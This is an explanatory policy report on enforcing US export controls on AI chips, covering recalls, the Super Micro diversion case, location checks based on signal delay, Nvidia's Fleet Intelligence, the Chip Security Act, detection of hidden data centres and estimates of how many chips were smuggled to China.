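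The short deadline is supposed to show that the chip was already in the country. BIS could also insist on an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, so that the owner could not easily ship the chip from a forbidden place. I would not rely too much on this, because a passenger could carry a chip back from southern China to Singapore on a flight of a few hours, and the owner could then give it to a courier there. That might work for one or two chips, but doing it for dozens at short notice would be difficult and risky.

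The great advantage of a recall is that staff examine the chip in a room the owner doesn't control. They still have to do more than read the label, because an owner might put the missing chip's serial number on a different chip or a replica. The embassies would also need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

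They also expect recalls to burden owners little, adding only a small fraction to the routine work of replacing faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent each year because of faults. But the added work depends on how much BIS wants to learn about each site. At the same rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. Recalling 59 chips would more than double the number of removals, and recalling 299, enough to detect a 1 per cent loss, would add more than six times the routine number.

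BIS could spread the burden by drawing 59 chips from a whole country. If the country had 200,000 chips, the recalls would add little to about 900 routine replacements. But if a single site had lost 2,500 of its 5,000 chips, only 1.25 per cent of the national stock would be missing, and the recall would have about an even chance of including at least one of the missing chips. A programme like this could deter smugglers at modest cost, but it would be a poor way to confirm that any particular data centre still had all its chips.

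### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men over Super Micro's servers: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order the servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many were shipped from the United States to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Prosecutors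 say servers worth at least $510 million went to China this way in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed that Company-1's orders were growing, held back shipments and began audits, according to the summary of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped control the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

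The group allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers for the company's auditors, some of them in a rented warehouse for an audit in August 2025. Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection that December. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* adds that Sun allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection. In announcing the charges, the Department of Justice described an "attempt" to pass the inspection but did not say whether the dummies fooled the officer.

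On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. The court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has been moved to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang has not appeared in court. The claims about Liaw and Chang are still allegations. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations in server purchases. Its Home Affairs Ministry complains that Super Micro has given only limited help, but the company says it has been responsive (Mint, *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*).

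If the prosecutors are right, the genuine servers had already gone to China and nearly all those shown to the inspectors were dummies (*f* was close to 1). Trying to start any one of the servers on show would have exposed the scheme, but reading serial numbers would not have, even with a larger sample. Avellar and Grunewald would use the serial number only as a first screen and confirm with attestation.

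That test would have been awkward to run in the warehouse. Servers in boxes have no network connection, and AI servers draw so much power that the inspector would have needed to arrange a supply in advance. She might also have asked why a company had left so much expensive equipment in boxes.

Document checks would probably have done less well. The real servers did go to Company-1, so the shipping records up to that point could have been genuine. But an auditor checking the false leases might have discovered that the data-centre space was not there by contacting the landlord or asking for the electricity bills. Checking the people present against a list of names and credentials sent in advance should have caught the defendant who allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant, unless his name was on the list.

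A live video tour would have shown rows of boxes with the right stickers. Permanent cameras could have worked much better, because surveillance cameras in the warehouse filmed Sun and the other broker preparing the dummies. An auditor who routinely received that footage would have seen the preparations before the inspection. The men would also have struggled to pass a random recall, since they would have had to remove particular chips from servers in China and bring them back across the border within two days.

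### How many checks BIS can make

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign buyer to see whether exported goods are where they should be and are being used as permitted. BIS called these checks "a critical element" of its work in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Its officers made more than 1,400 of them in 60 countries in the 2024 fiscal year, according to a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). That total includes checks on controlled goods of every kind, not just AI chips. BIS also processed over 45,000 licence applications in 2024, or about 32 for every check.

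The same amendment gives the number of export control officers abroad in 2025 as 11, while Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gives 12. With 11 officers, 1,400 checks a year is about 127 each, or one every two working days, including travel. That is too little time for the kind of inspection the Super Micro case requires. If an officer needed 15 minutes to start and test each server, a sample of 59 would take almost 15 hours.

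BIS has grown since then. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency, told a House committee in July 2026 that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. In his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), he asked Congress to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669. The request for BIS as a whole was $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027 impacting export controls enforcement*. Congress need not grant these requests in full.

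Kessler said the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Avellar and Grunewald also think $450 million would be less than BIS needs. Nobody seems to have worked out how large the gap is. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and estimated its staffing needs one year at a time.

Private auditors could do many of the visits, so Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit them. The alleged "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case suggests that companies should not choose their own auditors. BIS could also save its own officers for sites where a cheaper check, such as timing a chip's replies over a network, had already shown something odd.

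### Checks in China

More staff would not solve the problem in China, where BIS has to arrange end-use checks through the Ministry of Commerce, which can delay or refuse them. BIS therefore cannot make surprise inspections, and a dishonest company would have plenty of time to stage what the inspectors see. This affects the H200s that BIS may now license for China as well as older goods. BIS can write a right of access into a licence, but the buyer cannot promise that its government will let the inspectors in.

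In October 2022, Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, set out a policy to discourage foreign governments from refusing checks. A government had 60 days to allow a check after BIS asked for one. If it did not, BIS would start the process of adding the company to its Unverified List. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to supply a listed company, and they need a signed statement from it before sending goods that require no licence. If the government blocked the check for another 60 days, BIS would move to add the company to the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, which usually cuts a company off from most American technology.

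The policy punishes a company for its government's decision, which is hard on one that has done nothing wrong. But it gives the company a strong reason to ask its government to cooperate, and there is some evidence that this worked. In December 2022, BIS took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after the ministry allowed checks on them.

The list is still in use, and Avellar and Grunewald include it among those exporters should consult before a sale. It is less clear whether the two 60-day limits still apply. Kessler mentioned neither the limits nor checks in China when he testified about enforcement in July 2026.

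The threat only works on companies with something to lose. A company already on the Entity List, or one that buys all its chips from smugglers, has little reason to lobby for an inspection. For licensed buyers, recalls might avoid part of the problem, because a company in Shanghai could send a chip to the US consulate there without letting an inspector into its data centre. The Chinese government could still forbid companies to take part, and BIS would then have to decide whether to stop the next shipment.

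## Checking a chip's location from a distance

Inspections and recalls require someone to handle the chips and a host government that allows it. Avellar and Grunewald describe another check that needs no access to the building. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must have come from nearby. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method "high" for effectiveness, the same as an on-site inspection, and "not invasive" for access.

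### Timing the reply

Engineers call the trusted computer a landmark server. The check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key, as in attestation.
3. The chip returns the signed number, and the landmark stops the clock.
4. The landmark checks the signature and converts the time into a maximum distance.

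The number has to be new each time, or the owner could record an old reply and play it back from a computer next to the landmark.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km in a millisecond (ms). The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of reply time allows at most 100 km of distance:

maximum distance = reply time in ms × 200 km ÷ 2

Suppose a buyer has declared a chip in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply from it after 10 ms. The chip is at most 1,000 km from the landmark. Mainland China is about 2,200 km from Singapore at its closest, and the Chinese island of Hainan is just under 2,000 km away, so the chip is in neither. It could be in Jakarta instead of Johor, but that may not matter to an official who only wants to keep chips out of China.

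Radio signals travel through air faster than light travels through fibre, at almost 300,000 km a second, and an evader could use radio for part of the route. A cautious verifier therefore allows 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip time.

| Reply time to Singapore | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Excludes mainland China and Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes |
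| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only at fibre speed |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | No |

The reply time includes the chip's processing time. If the signal spends 6 ms on the network and the chip needs 20 ms to sign, the landmark records 26 ms. At fibre speed, this raises the limit on the chip's distance from 600 km to 2,600 km, which is far enough to reach southern China. The verifier could subtract the 20 ms, but only if she is sure nobody can make the chip sign faster. If an evader cuts the signing time to 5 ms, the chip could be 1,500 km farther away than she calculates. A better design keeps slow work out of the timed exchange. For example, the landmark and the chip could establish a shared secret beforehand, so the reply needs only a quick calculation.

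Cables add delay too, because they rarely run straight and the equipment along the way holds each message briefly. Bangkok is about 1,400 km from Singapore, so a reply through fibre takes at least 14 ms. If the real route doubles that time, the test shows only that a chip in Bangkok is within 2,800 km of Singapore, which doesn't rule out China. A landmark in Bangkok would solve the problem, since China is more than 800 km from there. Hanoi is harder because it is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border. A landmark in the city would need a reply within 1.4 ms to rule out China, or within about 0.9 ms if the limit assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

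### Slow replies and silence

A slow reply does not show that a chip is far away, because the network may have been busy or the owner may have delayed the reply. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes over 200 ms could have come from anywhere. Deliberate delays can therefore hide a chip's location, but they cannot make the chip seem closer than it is. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests treating an unusually wide range of possible locations as a warning sign.

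A change in a chip's response time can reveal more than a single measurement. If a chip has answered in 8 ms for six months and now takes 60 ms, someone should check whether it has moved. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that has done much of the research on this method, cautions that a new network connection could cause the same delay.

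Reply times can also provide evidence that an owner has lied about a chip's location. A reply within 1 ms to a landmark in Hong Kong puts a chip within 100 km of it, assuming the signal travels at fibre speed. That would be strong evidence against an owner who had declared the chip in Malaysia. But a smuggler can avoid this by slowing the chip's replies or keeping it off the internet. The method is therefore better at confirming honest owners' declarations than at catching smugglers, and it leaves officials with a list of chips whose locations are unconfirmed. To draw up that list, they need a register of every exported chip and its declared location, which IAPS also recommends.

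Many of the chips that fail to reply to a location check will not have been smuggled. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, and that large operators seldom run all their chips at once. Suppose a country has 200,000 declared chips, of which 2,000 have been smuggled out, and 5 per cent of the rest are offline on the day of the check. Officials would find 11,900 chips that did not reply, only 17 per cent of them smuggled. If owners had a month to get each chip to reply, and only 0.5 per cent of the chips that had not been smuggled still failed, the list would shrink to 2,990, of which two-thirds would be smuggled. BIS could use this shorter list to send inspectors to the right sites.

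Chips in lorries and warehouses also do not respond, and Avellar and Grunewald accept that the method cannot detect a diversion in transit. This is a serious gap because, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, investigators have found that smuggling typically happens at this stage. But a diverted chip would never respond from its declared destination, so a rule could require a first response within, say, 60 days of delivery. In the Super Micro case, thousands of servers ordered by one company in Southeast Asia would have missed that deadline, and officials could have asked to see them running.

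### Satellites and internet addresses

Satellite positioning is far more precise, but the chip or the machine around it would have to work out its own position and report it. IAPS says someone can fake the satellite signals with about $200 of equipment. Data centre walls also tend to block genuine signals.

An internet address is even easier to disguise. A customer in China can send traffic through a computer in Singapore and appear to be there, but the detour makes the reply slower.

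| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 3 to 100 metres | Cheap to fake, and unreliable indoors |
| Nearby phone masts or wifi | 50 to 500 metres | Relies on insecure public signals, and usually needs an added antenna |
| Internet address | Often enough to suggest a country | The user can route traffic through another country |
| Signal delay | 10 to 1,000 km | Needs a landmark nearby and a working connection |

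Critics cited by CSIS argue that evaders could defeat location checks with relays and artificial delays, especially where a state controls the network. This is a strong objection to relying on internet addresses, but a weaker one to using a distance limit based on response time, because relays and delays only make that limit larger. China could use its control of the cables to stop every chip in the country from proving where it is, but that control alone could not make a chip in Shanghai look as if it were in Singapore.

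### Faking a quick reply

To make a distant chip look close, an evader has to get a valid signature to the landmark sooner than one could arrive from the chip. The evader could extract the chip's secret key and put it in an ordinary computer near the landmark. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip and is very hard to remove. Someone with the right tools and physical access might still be able to extract it.

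An evader could also take over a landmark and make it record false times. If several landmarks with different operators checked each chip, he would have to corrupt every one close enough to expose him. The landmarks could also time one another, since the distances between them are known.

IAPS also warns about "dark fibre", unused cables that someone can lease for private traffic. Messages on these cables avoid the congestion of the public internet, so a chip can seem closer than it is. This only fools a verifier who estimates distance from typical internet speeds. Using the speed of light in a vacuum instead allows for the fastest possible link, but it gives wider circles and will probably require more landmarks.

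FAI's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports location checks, accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter large projects, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That argument is good if the evader has to extract each key separately, but it fails if one flaw exposes the keys of a whole generation of chips. A state's intelligence agency is more likely than a smuggler to find such a flaw. IAPS, which also supports location checks, expects that combining them with a register would make large-scale faking impractical for most non-state evaders.

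The method is also too coarse to show which building a chip is in, which BIS needs to know where a licence allows the chip to be in China. To place a chip within 1 km, the landmark would have to time its reply to within about ten millionths of a second, and any uncertainty in the chip's signing time would be far larger than that.

### What it would cost

The manufacturer would need to update the chips' firmware, the basic software built into a device, and someone would have to run the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the update would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, assuming 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. At the top end, the landmarks would cost about a tenth of BIS's current enforcement budget.

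IAPS has also given a much lower estimate of under $1 million to set up a system and maintain it for several years, presumably with far fewer landmarks. These estimates all come from IAPS research, but the general conclusion has some independent support. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another research group, found in September 2026 that signal checks were the cheapest of the options Congress was considering, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

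CSIS adds the cost of compliance staff, audits and investigations. These costs could easily exceed the cost of the servers, because someone has to follow up on each chip that doesn't respond.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Researchers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 using servers from Google's cloud service as landmarks, which suggests that much of the equipment for a full network could be rented. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

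Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install the software to monitor the condition and performance of their chips. Before the release, an Nvidia official said it would also estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World. The company planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was looking at ways to support older ones. Nvidia confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026)).

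The tool was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make it compulsory for some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States. At the time, Nvidia's exports were under scrutiny because of its dealings with Megaspeed. The cloud companies must use the tool to verify the location and identity of their chips for Commerce Department audits, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalty for ignoring it would be (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

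Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024, with a range of tens of thousands to a million. Few of the smuggled chips are probably among those covered, because smugglers have no reason to install the tool. The new requirement helps where Nvidia knows the customer and can withhold the next delivery, but it is much less effective against a company that buys through several resellers.

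Fleet Intelligence is not independent verification. If the chip signs its replies, BIS has less need to trust the customer, who cannot forge a signature or make a distant chip's reply arrive early. But BIS still has to trust Nvidia, which designs the chips, runs the servers that time the replies, and earns money from the customers it is checking. When BIS licenses chips for China, it requires testing by a laboratory with no financial stake in the sale, a condition Nvidia could not meet for its own chips.

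The main danger is probably that a seller will be slow to question a good customer whose chips have stopped responding, or will accept a weak excuse. Outright falsification is less likely, because Nvidia would risk far more than one customer's business if officials found out. The charges in Taiwan against a senior Nvidia manager, if true, also show that an employee's interests can differ from the company's.

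BIS could reduce this problem at modest cost. It could run some landmarks itself or hire an auditor to run them, choose which chips to test and when, and receive the raw reply times. It would still rely on Nvidia's record of the keys, but embassy staff could check that record against chips they had recalled. Avellar and Grunewald's outline shares some of the weakness of Nvidia's tool, because the manufacturers would run the landmarks, and exporters or chip owners would start the checks when BIS asked.

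### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can drop its own requirement at any time, but the Chip Security Act would write checks on exported chips into law. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it on 9 May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill six days later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The first version would have required location verification within 180 days of enactment.

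Industry groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, objected in July 2025 that the tracking requirements were "burdensome" and asked for a technical review first. Critics also argued that major design changes take two or three years. Supporters replied that the chips already contain the necessary keys, so new software would be enough. IAPS thought the work could take as little as six months.

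A version from that same month, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), loosened the bill by allowing site audits or company certifications as alternatives to signal checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the United States needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

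In June 2026 the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. The text he offered, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Any of these could qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US company that keeps control of them or another body the Secretary considers reliable
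- timed replies to a trusted landmark server
- another mechanism that the Secretary finds convincing

The Act could therefore become law without requiring anyone to time a chip's replies. The Secretary could also set different requirements for different regions and companies, or waive them if they harmed US competitiveness too much and certain other conditions were met. If the President signed this version on 31 December 2026, the Secretary would have to send Congress a report on the options by late July 2027, issue draft regulations by late September and issue a final rule by the end of that year. Stronger mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030.

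The text would also let the Secretary keep a record of each chip's location and user, which is the register that both recalls and delay checks need. The final rule could also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries, including when the chip stopped responding for no known reason.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the committee's version should ask for random or very short-notice audits instead of "periodic" ones. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the allegedly staged audits in the Super Micro case suggest that the objection is sound.

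The industry's claim that checks might be impossible is now much less convincing. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor and former physicist, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about his account. Nvidia's announcement at the end of that month is better evidence that checks are possible, because a company can hardly require customers to use a tool that cannot work. But nobody has published a test of the tool against an owner who is trying to cheat.

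Nvidia also signalled that it was open to supporting government limits on exports to US adversaries, which a Reuters article in The Standard called "a notable shift". Infobae reported that in October Nvidia was still describing as insignificant the diversion that authorities and reporters had found.

On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland cites unnamed sources who said that the sponsors needed no further approval from congressional leaders and that the Act had changed little. Eastland describes the Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congress still had to release and pass the defence bill before the Act could become law. The Act's chances looked good, since Congress has passed such a bill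 every year for half a century.

### Back doors and kill switches

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A back door is a hidden way into a system for someone other than its owner. CSIS reports that the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal a user's location or let someone disable them remotely. Nvidia denied this, stating publicly that its chips had no back doors or kill switches, which are remote commands that disable a chip. It also argued that adding either would be a bad idea.

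For a location check, the landmark needs only a signature and a time. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that the exchange would not reveal what the customer was doing with the chip, or even exactly where it was.

Opponents compare the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government project to put encryption that officials could unlock into phones. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The comparison is technically poor, because a timed signature does not let officials read private messages as Clipper did. But Clipper also damaged foreign buyers' trust in American products, and a location check could do the same even if it is harmless.

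Foreign buyers also have some reason to worry about the restrictions that might follow. IAPS mentions "region locking" as a possible later step, in which a chip would slow down or stop working if nobody could verify its location. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would come much closer to a kill switch, because an advanced chip would have to verify that it had a licence before connecting.

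Huizenga's text does not ban the Secretary from requiring kill switches. It only provides that nothing in the section may be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. The same clause leaves the Secretary's other export control powers intact. Supporters therefore overstate the Act when they claim, as CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* does, that it "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. Congress could ban such requirements by writing "the Secretary may not require".

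Nvidia's approach raises a separate privacy question because Fleet Intelligence also collects data on the health and performance of a customer's chips. A small program that only responded to landmarks would need much less information and give an attacker less to exploit. Nvidia could also publish the program's code for customers to inspect.

Location verification could raise or lower chip sales. CSIS fears that buyers will turn to suppliers whose chips come without American monitoring. IAPS expects that verification could help trade, because a government that can see where chips are has less need to restrict whole countries. Under Huizenga's text, the Secretary would recommend where BIS could loosen its controls for chips with security mechanisms. A data centre in Malaysia might willingly answer a landmark if that got its next shipment approved sooner. Chinese companies may not have the choice,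 since their own regulator could forbid them to answer.

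## Finding chips and data centres that nobody declared

Inspections, recalls and timed replies all rely on a list of declared chips. A state could honestly declare 50,000 chips, run another 20,000 in an undeclared building, and pass all of these checks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden capacity is the first part of a verification regime to fail when smaller amounts of computing power start to matter.

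### Power, cooling and satellite images

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so a large one needs a big power supply and conspicuous cooling equipment. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts (MW) by themselves, and 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network. That is 1.5 kilowatts (kW) a chip, so a cluster of 200,000, which would have been among the largest in the world in 2025, needs about 300 MW. For the 758 H100s that exceed the US remote-access limit, the sum is:

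758 × 1.5 kW ≈ 1.1 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the cooling equipment at three sizes:

| H100s | Power at 1.5 kW each | Cooling equipment visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.15 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on something the size of a 12-metre container |

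One estimate is that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, but its proponents acknowledge that it rests on a single analysis. In that analysis, a program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Recognising a data centre in an image is also easier than searching a country for one. If the program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about a thousand false leads. Epoch AI, a research group, maps data centres from satellite images, permits and company documents. According to 404 Media, it warns that it will miss some obscure sites and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power.

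Electricity records have a similar limit. A customer drawing 10 MW around the clock stands out, and there were probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres of that size in the world in 2023. But millions of commercial customers draw 100 kW, so a data centre that small is hard to pick out. The investigator also needs the electricity company's help, and a state can stay out of the company's records by generating its own power. A single US naval reactor can produce tens of megawatts or more (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*).

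Overhead monitoring can therefore find an undeclared site with tens of thousands of chips in one place, unless someone has disguised it well. It won't find a cluster at the US remote-access limit, a diverted shipment in a warehouse, or smuggled chips in a known data centre. It also can't show which customers a data centre serves. Newer chips make small clusters even harder to find. The 758 H100s that exceed the remote-access limit draw 531 kW at their rated power, excluding other equipment, while the 334 B200s that exceed it draw 334 kW.

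A state could also divide a large cluster into small ones. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres and used together for training over a network. Each site would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart think a government determined to cheat would accept even a 30 per cent increase in cost.

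Teague and colleagues considered putting a data centre on the seabed. At a depth of 35 metres, currents would usually disperse the heat before a satellite could detect it. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 km away, but ships and wind farms make similar sounds. The best chance of detection would be during construction, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables and fewer still can lay the heavy power cables required. Repairs would be a serious problem for the operator. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A mine or an ordinary-looking factory would be a better hiding place, because technicians could reach the equipment more easily.

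### Suppliers, witnesses and spies

Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for buildings. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Reports from these suppliers could account for every new chip, however small the buyer, but they become less useful each time someone resells the chip.

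Using sales records and other sources, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is very high, since a million H100s would need about 1,500 MW.

Whistleblowers can expose a site of any size, but a larger site has more people who might talk. Suppose each person who knows about a secret data centre has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is 95 per cent if 300 people know, but less than 10 per cent if only ten do. The chance per person may be far lower in a country that punishes informants harshly, and Baker and colleagues caution that the method depends on how loyal the accomplices are.

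Intelligence agencies can intercept messages or recruit an insider. There is no obvious minimum size of site that these methods can find either, and Koopmanschap and Barten did not try to estimate one. But the agency needs some idea of whom to target. A spy's tip and satellite images work well together, because confirming a suspicion about one building takes far less evidence than picking it out of a million.

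### Customs records

A diverted shipment usually leaves a trace in more than one country's customs data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, from a September 2026 comparison, that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the roughly $31,000 a chip implied by the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 100,000 chips.

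That assumes all the missing servers contained AI chips. Customs services may also differ in how they value goods or treat goods in transit, so the gap is good evidence of a problem but doesn't reliably show its size. A sudden rise in trade is even weaker evidence. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 per cent in a year, but Tom's Hardware noted that Malaysia's growing data centre industry might explain the rise.

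Shipment records can reveal much smaller quantities when someone has named the chip on the form. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in six months. Some of the shipment records had no weight or freight cost, or gave suspiciously round values, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. A careful smuggler would call the goods something else, and C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the trade.

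### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the best-documented recent estimate. It puts the chips smuggled to China through 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China.

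Epoch AI used two methods and blended the results. The first starts with cases that prosecutors or reporters have alleged, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90 per cent of that comes from just two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI then allows for false allegations and undetected smuggling. A simplified version of the calculation shows why the range is so wide. Suppose half the alleged amount, or 141,000, really reached China:

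- if 80 per cent of smuggling comes to light, the total is 176,000
- if 25 per cent does, it is 564,000
- if 10 per cent does, it is 1.4 million

Epoch AI's central detection rate of about 25 per cent is partly based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught as often as tax cheats. Cases also surface late. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that on 1 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, over servers worth more than $300 million that allegedly went to China in 2023 and 2024. Lui has not been convicted. Epoch AI could not have included the case in April.

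The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. It gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both ranges are so wide that they were likely to overlap anyway.

The Center for a New American Security's report, CNAS (2025), gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. Many were older A100s, so the total is equivalent to only about 103,000 H100s. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figure is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were recent, powerful models.

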